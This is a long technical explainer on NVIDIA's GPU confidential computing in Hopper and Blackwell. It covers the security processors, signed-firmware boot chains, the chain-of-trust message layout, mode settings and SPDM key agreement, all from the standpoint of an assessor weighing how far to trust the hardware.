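# NVIDIA's GPU security processors and what confidential computing asks you to trust

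## What GPU confidential computing is and which processors carry it out

Confidential computing is a way to run a workload on somebody else's machine so that neither the machine's owner nor the owner's software can read or alter it while it runs. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but data being processed in memory stayed readable to whoever controlled the machine. Intel and AMD narrowed that gap for ordinary processors (CPUs) with hardware that encrypts and isolates a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA then extended the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), first in its Hopper generation, whose best-known data-centre chip is the H100, and later in Blackwell.

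The typical user rents a GPU from a cloud company to process data that the company should not see. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*, a post about an early preview of the technology, gives examples such as patient records, borrowers' bank statements and the street images that Bosch collects to train driving software. A developer who runs a model on someone else's hardware may also need to keep the model itself secret.

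### Why the CPU's protection is not enough

A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Its software can encrypt a file before handing it to a network card or disk, which only carries the data and never needs the key. A GPU has to compute on what it receives. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the most detailed outside study of the H100's confidential mode, point out that code and data must therefore end up in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA isolates most of that memory as a "compute protected region", where the GPU can process data at full speed, as Fournet (2024) explains in *Confidential Computing*.

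The data reaches the GPU over PCIe, the standard bus between a CPU and its expansion cards. Normally, the hypervisor, the host program that creates and runs virtual machines, can map and read the GPU's memory, and everything on the bus travels in plain text, according to NVIDIA's patent application *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023). Someone with access to the server room can also record the traffic with an interposer, a piece of hardware that sits between the slot and the card. Engineers commonly use similar equipment, PCIe analysers, to debug new chips, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. The design therefore treats the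 bus as untrusted, and the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt what they exchange with session keys that they agree at start-up.

Encryption doesn't protect a customer's data if it goes to the wrong GPU. The host decides which GPU the customer's virtual machine receives. According to Microsoft, it could assign one that is badly configured, has outdated or malicious firmware, or lacks a confidential mode. The customer therefore needs proof of what the device is before sending it any data.

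The GPU also cannot provide the protection alone. The virtual machine holds the driver, one end of the encrypted channel, all the sensitive data before it moves to the GPU, and the authority to configure the GPU. If the hypervisor could read that machine's memory, it could read the session keys. NVIDIA therefore requires an Intel CPU with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the stronger AMD version, SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with memory. The CPU gives each virtual machine its own temporary key, and the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips. The GPU cannot read this private memory either, so the driver puts encrypted copies of the data in a shared "bounce buffer", and the GPU fetches them from there.

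A weakness in the CPU's scheme is therefore a weakness in the whole arrangement. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in TDX, all since 2022. In the documentation for its verification service, Intel for the same reason does not consider a check of the GPU alone a complete solution and prefers one that combines evidence from the CPU and the GPU.

### What the operator may do, and what is out of scope

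A threat model sets out which attackers a design should withstand and which it leaves aside. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for GPU confidential computing, the server's operator may control the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, access the host's memory, and record or alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. The operator can also access the GPU's settings with ordinary administration tools or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server board with its own network connection. The operator may even write new firmware to the GPU, move it from one customer's virtual machine to another, or remove it from its slot. None of these actions should expose the customer's data or alter the computation without the customer noticing.

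NVIDIA's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, lists these threats as in scope: software attacks, "basic physical attacks", rollback to older software, cryptographic attacks, and the replay of recorded data. It excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". Denial of service is hard to prevent, since whoever owns the building can cut the power. It should delay the customer's work without exposing secrets, because the keys are temporary and a reset of the GPU destroys them. Sophisticated physical attacks include opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or memory, which Gu and colleagues consider technically hard and likely to ruin the chip.

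NVIDIA distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" attacks mainly by example, and counts an interposer on the PCIe bus or the CPU's memory bus as basic. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply or clock so that a processor skips an instruction, which need not involve opening the package. NVIDIA evidently considered this attack, since Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) listed countermeasures against it among Hopper's security features in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference. However, the white paper's two lists do not place it in either category. An assessor whose operator has unsupervised physical access should ask NVIDIA where it belongs.

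Who counts as an outsider also varies. NVIDIA's documentation in late 2026 describes three arrangements, in which the customer controls a dedicated host, a virtual machine or a container. With a dedicated host, the customer still trusts its own host software and administrators, and only the infrastructure's owner is shut out. A buyer who wants protection from the host's administrators needs the virtual machine or the container. Gu and colleagues analyze the virtual machine arrangement.

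### Firmware, signatures and the root of trust

Firmware is the program that runs on a processor embedded in a chip, as opposed to the host's software. Some of the GPU's firmware is stored in flash memory on the card, and some comes with the driver. A hostile operator can tamper with both, so the GPU needs a way to reject firmware that has been altered or replaced.

The firmware check relies on digital signatures. NVIDIA uses a private key to compute a signature for each firmware file, and a processor with the matching public key can confirm that NVIDIA released exactly that file. The check doesn't show whether the code is free of flaws. An old release with a known vulnerability also has a valid signature, which is why the threat model includes a return to older software.

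The boot ROM performs the first check. It is the first code a processor runs, and it is fixed in silicon at the factory. Neither an attacker nor NVIDIA can change it after that, even to repair a flaw. The chip also has fuses, which are one-time programmable bits that hold secrets, settings and product limits. On the H100, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, fuses determine whether debugging is possible and whether confidential mode is available, and they record which firmware NVIDIA has revoked. Fuses also hold the private half of the GPU's identity key.

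A root of trust is the component that everyone assumes works correctly and that all later checks depend on. In NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, documentation for its Tegra chips, the root consists of the boot ROM and the fuses that NVIDIA programs, and each layer of software verifies the next. The same page says such a root is founded on immutability and formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification). Outsiders can accept the immutability because ROM is read-only by design, but they cannot repeat the proof because NVIDIA does not publish the code.

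A remote user can learn the result of these checks through attestation. The GPU produces a signed report containing hashes (short fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, and the user compares them with the values NVIDIA has published for genuine versions.

### The processors by job

Three small processors and a group of data movers share this work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the first of them to start. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host's CPU, and has finished its secure boot by the time a driver loads. It then checks the signed first-stage firmware that starts the rest of the boot. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip checks the FSP's firmware even earlier.

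The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip. The driver used to set the GPU's control registers one by one, but now it sends higher-level commands that the GSP turns into register settings. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a summary of a talk by NVIDIA's Frans Sijstermans, describes the GSP as having full access to the GPU, including its memory. In confidential mode, the GSP also agrees on the master secret with the driver. A firmware bug could therefore do more damage in the GSP than in any of the GPU's other processors. Gu and colleagues extracted the encodings of 1,588 command types from the GSP's interface with the driver, which gives some idea of how much code the GSP needs to handle them.

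SEC2, a security processor with narrower duties, decrypts and verifies work that arrives from the virtual machine and erases protected memory when a program frees it. It can decrypt but not encrypt. Gu and colleagues found keys for data sent to SEC2 but none for data sent back, and they could not explain why.

The copy engines move data in bulk and have their own encryption hardware. When a customer loads a data set, the driver encrypts it into the bounce buffer. A copy engine then fetches it across PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results leave by the reverse route. The hardware blocks the engines that do the arithmetic from accessing memory outside the protected region, so they cannot send data out themselves.

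The table, based on the analysis by Gu and colleagues, shows which software in the virtual machine communicates with each engine. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs. The unified-memory driver moves data between CPU and GPU memory as programs need it.

| Engine | Software that communicates with it | Cryptographic work |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | Kernel-mode driver | Verifies firmware signatures |
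| GSP | Kernel-mode driver only | Agrees the master secret; encrypts and decrypts commands and small transfers |
| SEC2 | Kernel-mode driver, unified-memory driver, CUDA user-mode driver | Decrypts and verifies |
| Copy engines | Kernel-mode driver, unified-memory driver, CUDA user-mode driver | Encrypt, decrypt and verify bulk data |

SEC2 and the copy engines accept work from the part of the driver that runs inside ordinary programs. An attacker without administrator rights in the virtual machine could therefore, in principle, reach a flaw in either.

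### From Falcon to RISC-V

All three processors descend from Falcon (short for "fast logic controller"), a microcontroller that NVIDIA designed and used for years to control many of the blocks in a GPU. In slides for a RISC-V workshop, NVIDIA (2016) described Falcon as more than ten years old and present in over fifteen different hardware engines. It suited this role because it took up little silicon, tolerated slow memory and had security functions, including privileged modes for signed code. NVIDIA estimates that it shipped about three billion Falcons.

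By 2016 NVIDIA's Falcon core was no longer adequate. It was a 32-bit core with a small address range, no data cache and no memory protection, and it could not run a full operating system. NVIDIA wanted 64-bit addresses and at least twice the speed in less than a tenth of a square millimetre. According to its slides, ARM's A53 and A9 cores were too large, ARM's R5 and a Synopsys core lacked 64-bit addressing, and an improved Falcon would still have been too slow. NVIDIA chose RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic operations a processor can execute) that anyone may implement and extend, and built its own core. On the standard Dhrystone test, the new core did nearly three times as much work per clock cycle as Falcon, in about twice the area.

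NVIDIA began switching to RISC-V cores in 2016. Its chipsets now typically contain 10 to 40 of them, and RISC-V International reports that the company passed one billion shipped in 2024. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025), the abstract of a talk by NVIDIA security staff, gives the same figures, though both sources' figures come from NVIDIA. The new cores added memory protection and a small "separation kernel" that isolates programs running on the same core, and NVIDIA has since hardened the cores further.

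"Open" here applies to the instruction set. NVIDIA designed the cores, and most of the firmware on them is closed. The old terms are still in use and can mislead. The Linux kernel documentation expands FMC, the name of the first-stage firmware, as "Falcon Microcontroller", although the processors concerned are RISC-V. Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code".

### Conflicting accounts of who does what

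Public sources disagree about two of the most sensitive jobs: switching the GPU into confidential mode and signing the attestation report.

In their GTC talk, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud assigned both roles to the FSP, as Gu and colleagues report. Their diagrams of Hopper show the FSP and the GSP but not SEC2, which appears only in the diagram of the older A100. A year later, Fournet, at Microsoft, labelled the H100's evidence "FSP Attestation". The Linux kernel documentation supports the part about confidential mode, which it lists among the settings that software can read and change through the FSP.

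As Gu and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's patents, it is instead SEC2 that creates the protected region, switches the mode and generates the report, and only SEC2 can read the identity key in the fuses. But patent language is a weak guide because it can be very broad. NVIDIA's 2023 application, for example, assigns attestation to "a combination of hardware, firmware, and microcode", which would fit almost any design.

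A reply in a 2024 NVIDIA developer forum thread on SEC2 and the root of trust gives a third version. According to the reply, the GSP does the signing, in a partition reserved for attestation.

The A100 probably explains part of the confusion. In the preview that Microsoft describes, SEC2 did generate the reports, and it also held the session key and decrypted incoming data. Microsoft and NVIDIA opened that preview in spring 2022, and the patent application claims priority from a filing of 21 March 2022, so its text may well reflect how the A100 divided the work. Gu and colleagues also suspect that functions moved between processors from one generation to the next. Functions may still be moving, since they conclude from the driver's code that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell. The Linux kernel documentation, however, excludes SEC2 from the boot of both generations.

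The evidence favors the GSP as the processor that does the signing on Hopper. In the certificate chain that Gu and colleagues describe, the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. This agrees with the forum reply but is hard to reconcile with their statement that only SEC2 can read the key. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the firmware is closed. When a user asked in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2* how SEC2 and the copy engines work, the answer was that these are internal names that NVIDIA does not document further.

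The split between FSP and SEC2 matters when NVIDIA announces a vulnerability in the firmware of one processor. A customer then needs to know whether an attacker could have used the flaw to reach the signing key and forge the reports the customer relied on. Gu and colleagues argue that the split makes no difference to security because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary, which is right for someone deciding whether to trust the GPU as a whole.

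### What an assessor has to establish

Anyone deciding how far to rely on one of these GPUs has four things to find out:

- What firmware did the processors load, and would they have refused an old release with a known hole?
- Who holds the keys, from the one with which NVIDIA signs firmware to the session keys in the virtual machine?
- What does a valid attestation report prove about the chip at the other end of the bus, and about the CPU beside it?
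- How much of this can anyone outside NVIDIA inspect? The company publishes the source code of its kernel-mode and unified-memory drivers and of its attestation tools. The CUDA runtime, the user-mode driver and the firmware inside the GPU are closed.

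## How signed firmware is loaded, from Falcon to Blackwell

Between Ampere (the A100's generation) and Hopper, NVIDIA moved the start of the GPU's chain of signature checks to a new processor, the FSP, and took most of the work away from the driver. The new design keeps much of the vocabulary of the old one, which was built around NVIDIA's Falcon microcontroller, and the Linux driver still reaches the FSP through its Falcon code.

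### Falcon's three privilege levels

A Falcon core has its own small memories for instructions and data, plus a copy unit that fetches code from outside the core. The driver on the CPU starts a core by resetting it, having the copy unit load a program, and running that program. The core's mode determines what the program may do. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes three modes, and Courbot and Krummrich define the same three in the source code of Nova, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs.

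| Mode | Privilege level | What checks the signature | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy secure | 3 | The Falcon's boot ROM | Almost everything on the chip |
| Light secure | 2 | Code already running in heavy secure mode | Some privileged functions |
| Non-secure | 0 | Sources differ | No privileged functions |

To start heavy secure code, the driver first writes parameters to the boot ROM's registers. These parameters give the signature's location, the processors the program is valid for, and an ID number used to find a fuse register. The copy unit then loads the program into the Falcon's own memory, where the boot ROM checks the signature. The program gets heavy secure privileges only if it passes this check.

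In their comments, Courbot and Krummrich connect the fuse register with the signature check but do not explain what the register holds. It most likely records which versions NVIDIA has revoked, since NVIDIA uses fuses for that purpose elsewhere. A separate ID for each program would also let NVIDIA revoke one program without affecting the others.

The boot ROM can check firmware with either AES or 3,072-bit RSA, and Nova uses only RSA. With RSA, the signature is a number *s* that NVIDIA derives from a hash of the program, and the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*. The chip computes *s*ᵉ mod *n* and compares the result with its own hash of the program, padded to the right length. Knowing *n* and *e* does not help anyone produce a valid *s*. With AES, the same secret key both creates and checks the authentication code, so every chip that checks firmware this way contains the secret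 an attacker would need to forge a valid code.

The CPU can load heavy secure code onto a Falcon, but it normally cannot load light secure code. A program already running in heavy secure mode has to load the light secure code, check its signature in software and start it, often on another Falcon.

For non-secure mode, the Linux kernel documentation describes much the same procedure and adds that the programs are typically signed, but Courbot and Krummrich define the mode as running unsigned code without privileges. An assessor should use the less favourable definition and assume that an attacker who controls the host can run arbitrary code in non-secure mode.

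Heavy secure code has to set up and fill the write-protected region, a part of GPU memory reserved for firmware, because the host CPU and light secure code lack the privilege to do so.

The host chooses which signed program to give the boot ROM, so an attacker who controls the host can load any heavy secure program that NVIDIA has signed and not revoked. If one of those programs has an exploitable flaw, the attacker can use it to try to take over almost the whole chip.

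### How Ampere boots

On Ampere, the driver has to run several signed programs on different processors in the right order:

1. After a reset, the GSP runs FWSEC (short for "firmware security") in heavy secure mode. FWSEC comes from the VBIOS, the firmware image in the card's flash memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, it verifies firmware before loading it onto other microcontrollers. One of these is the power management unit, which receives the code that initialises the device and runs it in light secure mode.
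2. The driver extracts FWSEC from the VBIOS and runs it on the GSP with a command called FRTS (Firmware Runtime Services). FWSEC then sets up the write-protected region and loads content into it.
3. The driver gives SEC2 a program called Booter. SEC2's boot ROM checks the signature, and SEC2 runs Booter in heavy secure mode.
4. Booter checks the signature of GSP-RM, the large firmware that manages the GPU, and starts it on the GSP in light secure mode.

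The chain of trust for GSP-RM therefore runs from SEC2's boot ROM through Booter. The processor that runs GSP-RM does not check it.

GSP-RM still needs SEC2 to run a small operating system, SEC2-RTOS, in light secure mode. Neither the CPU nor GSP-RM, which itself runs in light secure mode, is allowed to load light secure code. NVIDIA therefore interrupts GSP-RM. Following a sequence of instructions that the GSP supplies, the driver loads a heavy secure program onto the GSP, and this program loads SEC2-RTOS onto SEC2. The GSP then goes back to running GSP-RM.

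A design like this requires the driver to perform many steps correctly and gives an attacker several heavy secure programs to examine. Booter is an especially valuable target because it runs with full privileges and handles data the host has prepared. The 2026 attacks on the A100's chip, covered in a later section, involve a flaw in the Ampere booter.

### The external chip and the FSP on Hopper

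On Hopper boards with the external Microchip security chip, that chip first authenticates the FSP's firmware and loads it. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates the same firmware again. Gu and colleagues identify the external chip as the CEC1736 controller. On boards without it, only the boot ROM authenticates the firmware.

A user in the forum thread on SEC2 and the root of trust asked why NVIDIA added the external chip if the FSP can check its own firmware. According to the reply, which Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer, the external chip controls the card's flash memory and guards updates to it, so it made sense for the same chip to read and authenticate the contents. It can also attest to itself and to the flash contents out of band, meaning over the server's management connection. This attestation is mainly useful to the operator, who controls that connection, and less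 so to a customer in a virtual machine.

Because there are two checks, sources disagree about where the root of trust lies. The engineer considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts first. The Linux kernel documentation calls the FSP the GPU's "Internal Root of Trust", and NVIDIA's post *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* also places the root on the GPU. For a customer worried about physical tampering, the check inside the GPU matters more. An attacker with a soldering iron could in principle replace the external chip, but the new chip would still have to supply firmware that the FSP's boot ROM accepts.

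When the driver loads, it reads a status register every 10 milliseconds until the FSP reports success, and times out after five seconds, according to the source code that NVIDIA (2026) contributed to Nova.

### From the driver's message to a running GPU

Once the FSP is ready, the driver can start the GSP with a single request, called the chain-of-trust message. Gu and colleagues traced the sequence on an H100 by intercepting the steps that NVIDIA's own open-source kernel driver performs:

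1. The driver takes two firmware images from its own package, the FMC and GSP-RM, and copies them into unprotected system memory. It also calculates how much protected memory the firmware will need and records the figures in a separate data structure.
2. The driver sends the chain-of-trust message to the FSP, with the address of the FMC and the data needed to authenticate it.
3. The FSP copies the FMC image, checks its signature and lets it run.
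4. The FMC reads the driver's memory figures, sets aside a region of GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it and checks that the copy is authentic and complete.
5. The FMC directs the GSP to the first instruction of GSP-RM.

Steps 3 and 4 copy the firmware before checking it. This order matters because the original images sit in memory that a hostile host can change at any moment. If a processor checked an image there and then copied it, the host could swap the image in between. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, once the firmware is in place, hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset.

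The forum thread gives the order as FSP, GSP, then SEC2, from which Gu and colleagues infer that the GSP starts SEC2. They could not observe how, because the handover happens inside the chip. NVIDIA has thus reversed the order used on Ampere, where SEC2 had to run before the GSP could load its main firmware.

The sequence also divides control over firmware versions between the operator and the customer. The operator maintains the card's flash memory, which holds the FSP's firmware. The FMC and GSP-RM come with the driver, which the customer installs in a confidential virtual machine. The customer can therefore update GSP-RM by updating the driver, but depends on the operator to update the FSP's firmware.

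In confidential mode, the GPU also allows only one driver load per boot, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud. When the driver exits, the GPU locks itself until the next reset. A host therefore cannot start the GSP with its own driver and then pass the GPU to a customer with the GSP still running.

### What the chain-of-trust message contains

Nova's source code gives the exact layout of the message. The table below adds up the field sizes that NVIDIA defines there.

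| Content | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Protocol version and message size | 4 |
| Address of the FMC image in system memory | 8 |
| Location and size of the FRTS region | 24 |
| SHA-384 hash of the FMC | 48 |
| RSA public key | 384 |
| RSA signature | 384 |
| Address of the boot parameters | 8 |
| **Total** | **860** |

The version number refers to the format of the exchange, not the age of the firmware. According to a patch by Hubbard (2026), Hopper uses version 1 and Blackwell version 2. FWSEC had to set up the FRTS region on Ampere, but on Hopper and Blackwell the driver includes the region's location and size in the message.

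Two short headers precede these 860 bytes. One follows the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), an industry standard for messages between management chips. The other carries NVIDIA's vendor number and a message-type code, which is 0x14 for chain of trust. The FSP's reply includes an error code. The driver abandons the boot if the reply has the wrong form, answers the wrong command or reports an error.

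If a reply has no error code, the driver can conclude that the FSP accepted an FMC. The reply doesn't prove this to a customer, because its format doesn't include a signature.

The boot parameters are in a separate structure in system memory. Courtney (2026) reproduces its definition in a mailing-list review of another of Hubbard's Linux kernel patches. The structure has four parts: initial settings for the FMC, the location of the memory figures for GSP-RM, the location of GSP-RM's start-up arguments, and the location and size of a buffer for SPDM, the protocol by which the driver and GPU agree on a secret. The patch sets the SPDM part to zero. According to a comment in the code, the FSP on Blackwell gets the position of the write-protected region "from other sources", so the driver leaves the fields for that region empty too.

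NVIDIA's signature cannot cover these parameters because the driver creates them at each boot. The FMC must therefore treat them as input from a possible attacker and check every address and size before using it. Its code is closed, so outsiders cannot readily confirm that it does this correctly. A host has fewer privileged programs to attack on Hopper than on Ampere, but the FMC is still exposed to the host in some of the ways Booter was.

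### What has to anchor the public key

The Nova driver takes the hash, public key and signature for the signature check from the FMC's own file (NVIDIA, 2026). It requires the hash to be exactly 48 bytes long and rejects a key or signature longer than 384 bytes, but it does not examine the contents of any of the three.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP "verifies the signature against the provided public key and hash". Taken literally, that check would not stop an attacker, who could write a malicious FMC, sign it with a newly generated RSA private key, and provide the matching public key and hash.

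For the check to mean anything, the FSP must also compute its own hash of the image, rather than accept the one in the message, and compare the public key with something the sender cannot change.

Chip makers usually solve the second problem by storing a hash of the right key in the boot ROM or in fuses. A hash takes up much less room than the key, so the key can be stored with the firmware. The right key, or its hash, may instead be part of the FSP's firmware, which the boot ROM and any external chip have already authenticated.

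The kernel documentation, NVIDIA's driver code, and Gu and colleagues' analysis do not identify the anchor on Hopper or Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, which implies that an anchor exists, but they do not describe it. Its location would affect what NVIDIA could do if someone stole the signing key. NVIDIA could replace an anchor stored in updatable firmware but not one in ROM. If the anchor were in fuses, NVIDIA could switch to another key only if it had prepared for that in advance.

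An assessor can ask NVIDIA where the anchor is. Testing whether it exists is easier, since anyone with an H100 and an open-source driver could sign an FMC with a new key and see whether the FSP rejects it. A rejection would be good evidence of an anchor, but it would not show where the anchor is or who could change it.

A similar gap concerns old firmware. The message has no field for the FMC's version, so any check for a revoked release must rely on information inside the image or the GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list revocation among Hopper's features, but the public description of the message exchange does not mention it. The host could still offer an older FMC that NVIDIA has signed. If that release had been revoked, the FSP would have to detect this and refuse to load it.

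### How software reads and changes the GPU's settings

Software can also send the FSP messages to query or change the GPU's settings without installing new firmware. NVIDIA calls this protocol Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC). According to the Linux kernel documentation, the settings, or "knobs", include confidential mode, memory error correction, the configuration of NVLink connections between GPUs, and whether several virtual machines can share the GPU ("vGPU mode").

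Each knob has an identification number and two values. The active value applies to the current boot. The persistent value is in the InfoROM, a small store of configuration data on the card, and takes effect at later boots. To read a knob, the driver sends the knob's number and specifies which value to read, and the FSP returns an error status and a 16-bit value. NVIDIA's engineers documented the protocol when they needed it for vGPU support. Wang added the description to the kernel in a patch series that makes Nova read the vGPU knob, number 0x29, before it loads any firmware.

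Confidential mode has three possible settings:

- **Off** is normal operation.
- **On** activates all the protections and disables the performance counters, which might otherwise reveal something about the workload.
- **DevTools** is for developers who want to profile their programs. It switches the counters back on.

The operator chooses the GPU's mode with a command from the host over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the command writes the choice to the card's EEPROM (a rewritable memory chip) and that the GPU then needs a reset. Nobody can change the mode of a running GPU. The reset also erases the GPU's memory and session keys, whichever mode was chosen.

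The operator controls the switch that turns on protection against the operator. The design allows this because the attestation report records the mode, so a customer can refuse to send data to a GPU with the wrong setting. The report matters most for DevTools, which disables the security protections, according to NVIDIA's post. The driver still uses the same encrypted paths as in the On setting, so a program may run normally without any sign that the protections are missing.

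Nertney and Mandakolathur describe DevTools more favourably, as a mode with all encryption paths enabled and only the performance counters unblocked. The accounts are partly compatible, since data can be encrypted while the GPU's firewalls are down. Whichever is more accurate, a customer should accept only the On setting for real data.

A customer should also not rely on the settings protocol to find out the mode. The persistent value may differ from the active one if the operator has changed the setting since the last reset. The documented reply is also unsigned, so it is not protected against a host that can alter it.

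### What each generation added

NVIDIA's post gives a short history of its firmware protections since Volta, the generation of the V100. It lists the Turing and Ampere additions together, so it does not show which generation introduced each one.

| Generation | Protections added |
|---|---|
| Volta | Authentication of firmware with AES |
| Turing and Ampere | Encrypted firmware, revocation of firmware, countermeasures against fault injection |
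| Hopper | Root of trust on the chip, measured and attested boot |

Volta's authentication could detect corrupted or altered firmware, but it had the weakness of any scheme with a shared secret, as described above for Falcon. Public-key signatures remove that weakness. NVIDIA introduced them before Hopper, as Nova uses RSA for the Falcon boot ROMs that start Ampere. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list them among Hopper's security features, but their list covers everything that Hopper's confidential mode builds on, including older features.

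Encrypting firmware hides the code from anyone who copies the flash memory or unpacks the driver, which makes it harder for both attackers and independent reviewers to look for flaws. Encryption does not strengthen the signature check, which works equally well on readable code.

Revocation lets the GPU refuse an old release despite its valid signature. It only works if NVIDIA revokes the release and the card receives the change. Because fuses are permanent, a card that has revoked a version can never go back to it, even if the newer version causes trouble. NVIDIA and its customers therefore have a reason to use revocation cautiously.

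The countermeasures against fault injection protect the checks themselves, because even a correct signature check is useless if a fault makes the processor skip the instruction that acts on the result. NVIDIA says in its post that these countermeasures exist, but it does not describe them or report how well they worked in tests.

Measured boot, new in Hopper, supplies the firmware hashes for the attestation report. If the GPU accepts an old FMC because NVIDIA has not revoked it, the customer still has a chance to notice it in the report and decline to use the GPU.

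### Whether Blackwell boots through SEC2

The sources' disagreement about SEC2 on Blackwell, mentioned earlier, can be at least partly resolved. The Linux kernel documentation uses the phrase "no SEC2 involvement", and a comment in NVIDIA's Nova code says much the same. But Gu and colleagues found a route through SEC2 in NVIDIA's own kernel driver that works much like the FSP's.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. The kernel documentation describes how the driver starts GSP-RM, so "no SEC2 involvement" applies only to that step on Hopper. SEC2 still starts afterwards and is still used in confidential mode.

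The rest may be a difference between chips. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer, posted the error log of a GPU that had stopped working after more than 40 hours of normal use. At every boot, the driver reported that the "SEC2 secure boot partition timed out". The message came from a function whose name ends in GB20B, probably NVIDIA's name for the GPU in that machine. So at least one Blackwell product appears to boot through SEC2, as Gu and colleagues inferred.

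The DGX Spark does not offer confidential computing. According to a reply to a customer in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the limitation is specific to its GB10 chip, which combines an ARM processor with a Blackwell GPU. GB10 is easy to confuse with GB10x, the Nova code's label for the group of Blackwell chips that includes the large data-centre GPUs. GB10x chips use the FSP.

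Most likely, both accounts are right, but about different chips. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on an H100 and knew the Blackwell route only from driver code that supports many products. This explanation rests on thin evidence, a function name in one user's log. Even so, the FSP sequence is the better-supported account for a data-centre Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, because NVIDIA's engineers wrote the Nova code to boot those chips that way.

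These sources also use inconsistent names. Of the two expansions of FMC, "First Mutable Code" is the better description, because the FMC is a program and not a processor. It is the first changeable code to run on the GSP, although the FSP runs its own changeable firmware earlier. Hubbard also expanded FSP as "Firmware System Processor" instead of "Foundation Security Processor" in an early version of the Nova patches.

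A more substantial inconsistency concerns where the FMC runs. According to a comment in the NVIDIA code that reads the firmware file, the FSP runs it. Gu and colleagues call the program "GSP-FMC" and place it after the GSP's own boot ROM in the certificate chain. The GSP is more plausible, because the program finishes by starting GSP-RM on that processor. If the FMC does run there, a flaw in it would give an attacker control of the GSP before its main firmware starts, but not automatically control of the FSP.

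### Rubin

Much less is public about how Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, boots. Hubbard's June 2026 patch lists architectures only up to Blackwell, and the kernel's description of the FSP covers only Hopper and Blackwell. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Prepares For Next-Gen GPUs* reports that Nova's developers have prepared for future GPUs that the driver will identify through a different register, and says these are probably Rubin. Because the register only identifies the chip, this change doesn't show how the chip checks its firmware.

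NVIDIA changed the message format between Hopper and Blackwell. On the DGX Spark, which is also a Blackwell system, another processor seems to have taken over the FSP's role in starting the GSP. Rubin's boot sequence may therefore differ from Hopper's, so buyers of Rubin systems should ask NVIDIA for it.

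## How session keys are agreed and GPU memory is closed off

Signed firmware gives the GPU a known program to run, but the host still sits between that program and the customer's virtual machine. The driver and the GPU therefore need secrets that the host cannot learn, and the GPU must close the other routes into its memory.

### The handshake between the driver and the GSP

The driver opens the exchange with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard with which software can check a device's identity and agree on a secret with it. The driver is the "requester" and the GSP is the "responder". According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, they use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which two parties can carry out in full view of an eavesdropper:

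1. Both sides know a large prime number *p* and a second number *g*. Neither is secret.
2. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*.
3. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*.
4. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. Both get *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*.

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the driver sends 8, the GPU sends 19, and both compute 2. The host sees only 23, 5, 8 and 19. Cryptographers consider it infeasible to compute the result from those four values when the numbers are realistically large. Modern systems usually run the same exchange with points on an elliptic curve.

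Diffie-Hellman alone doesn't protect against a host that alters the messages. The hypervisor could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign the exchange with a key that its certificate covers. The driver can then verify that the number it received came from a genuine NVIDIA GPU, as long as the GPU's identity key is still secret.

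It is less clear which firmware answers the driver. Gu and colleagues place the session before the launch of GSP-RM in one passage and after it in another. The boot parameters that the driver passes to the FMC include the address of an SPDM buffer, which suggests that the session comes before the launch. If so, the FMC, a small first-stage program, handles the master secret before the much larger GSP-RM starts.

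The GPU allows only one driver load per boot, so administrators have to run an NVIDIA background program that keeps the driver loaded even when nothing is using the GPU. Otherwise the session keys would be lost and the GPU would need a reset.

### How one secret becomes 44 keys

The handshake produces one master secret, and both sides derive every other key from it. They usually do this with a key derivation function, which takes a secret and a label and returns a key, so both sides can compute the same key without sending it. Different labels give keys that appear unrelated, and someone who steals one derived key cannot work out the master secret from it.

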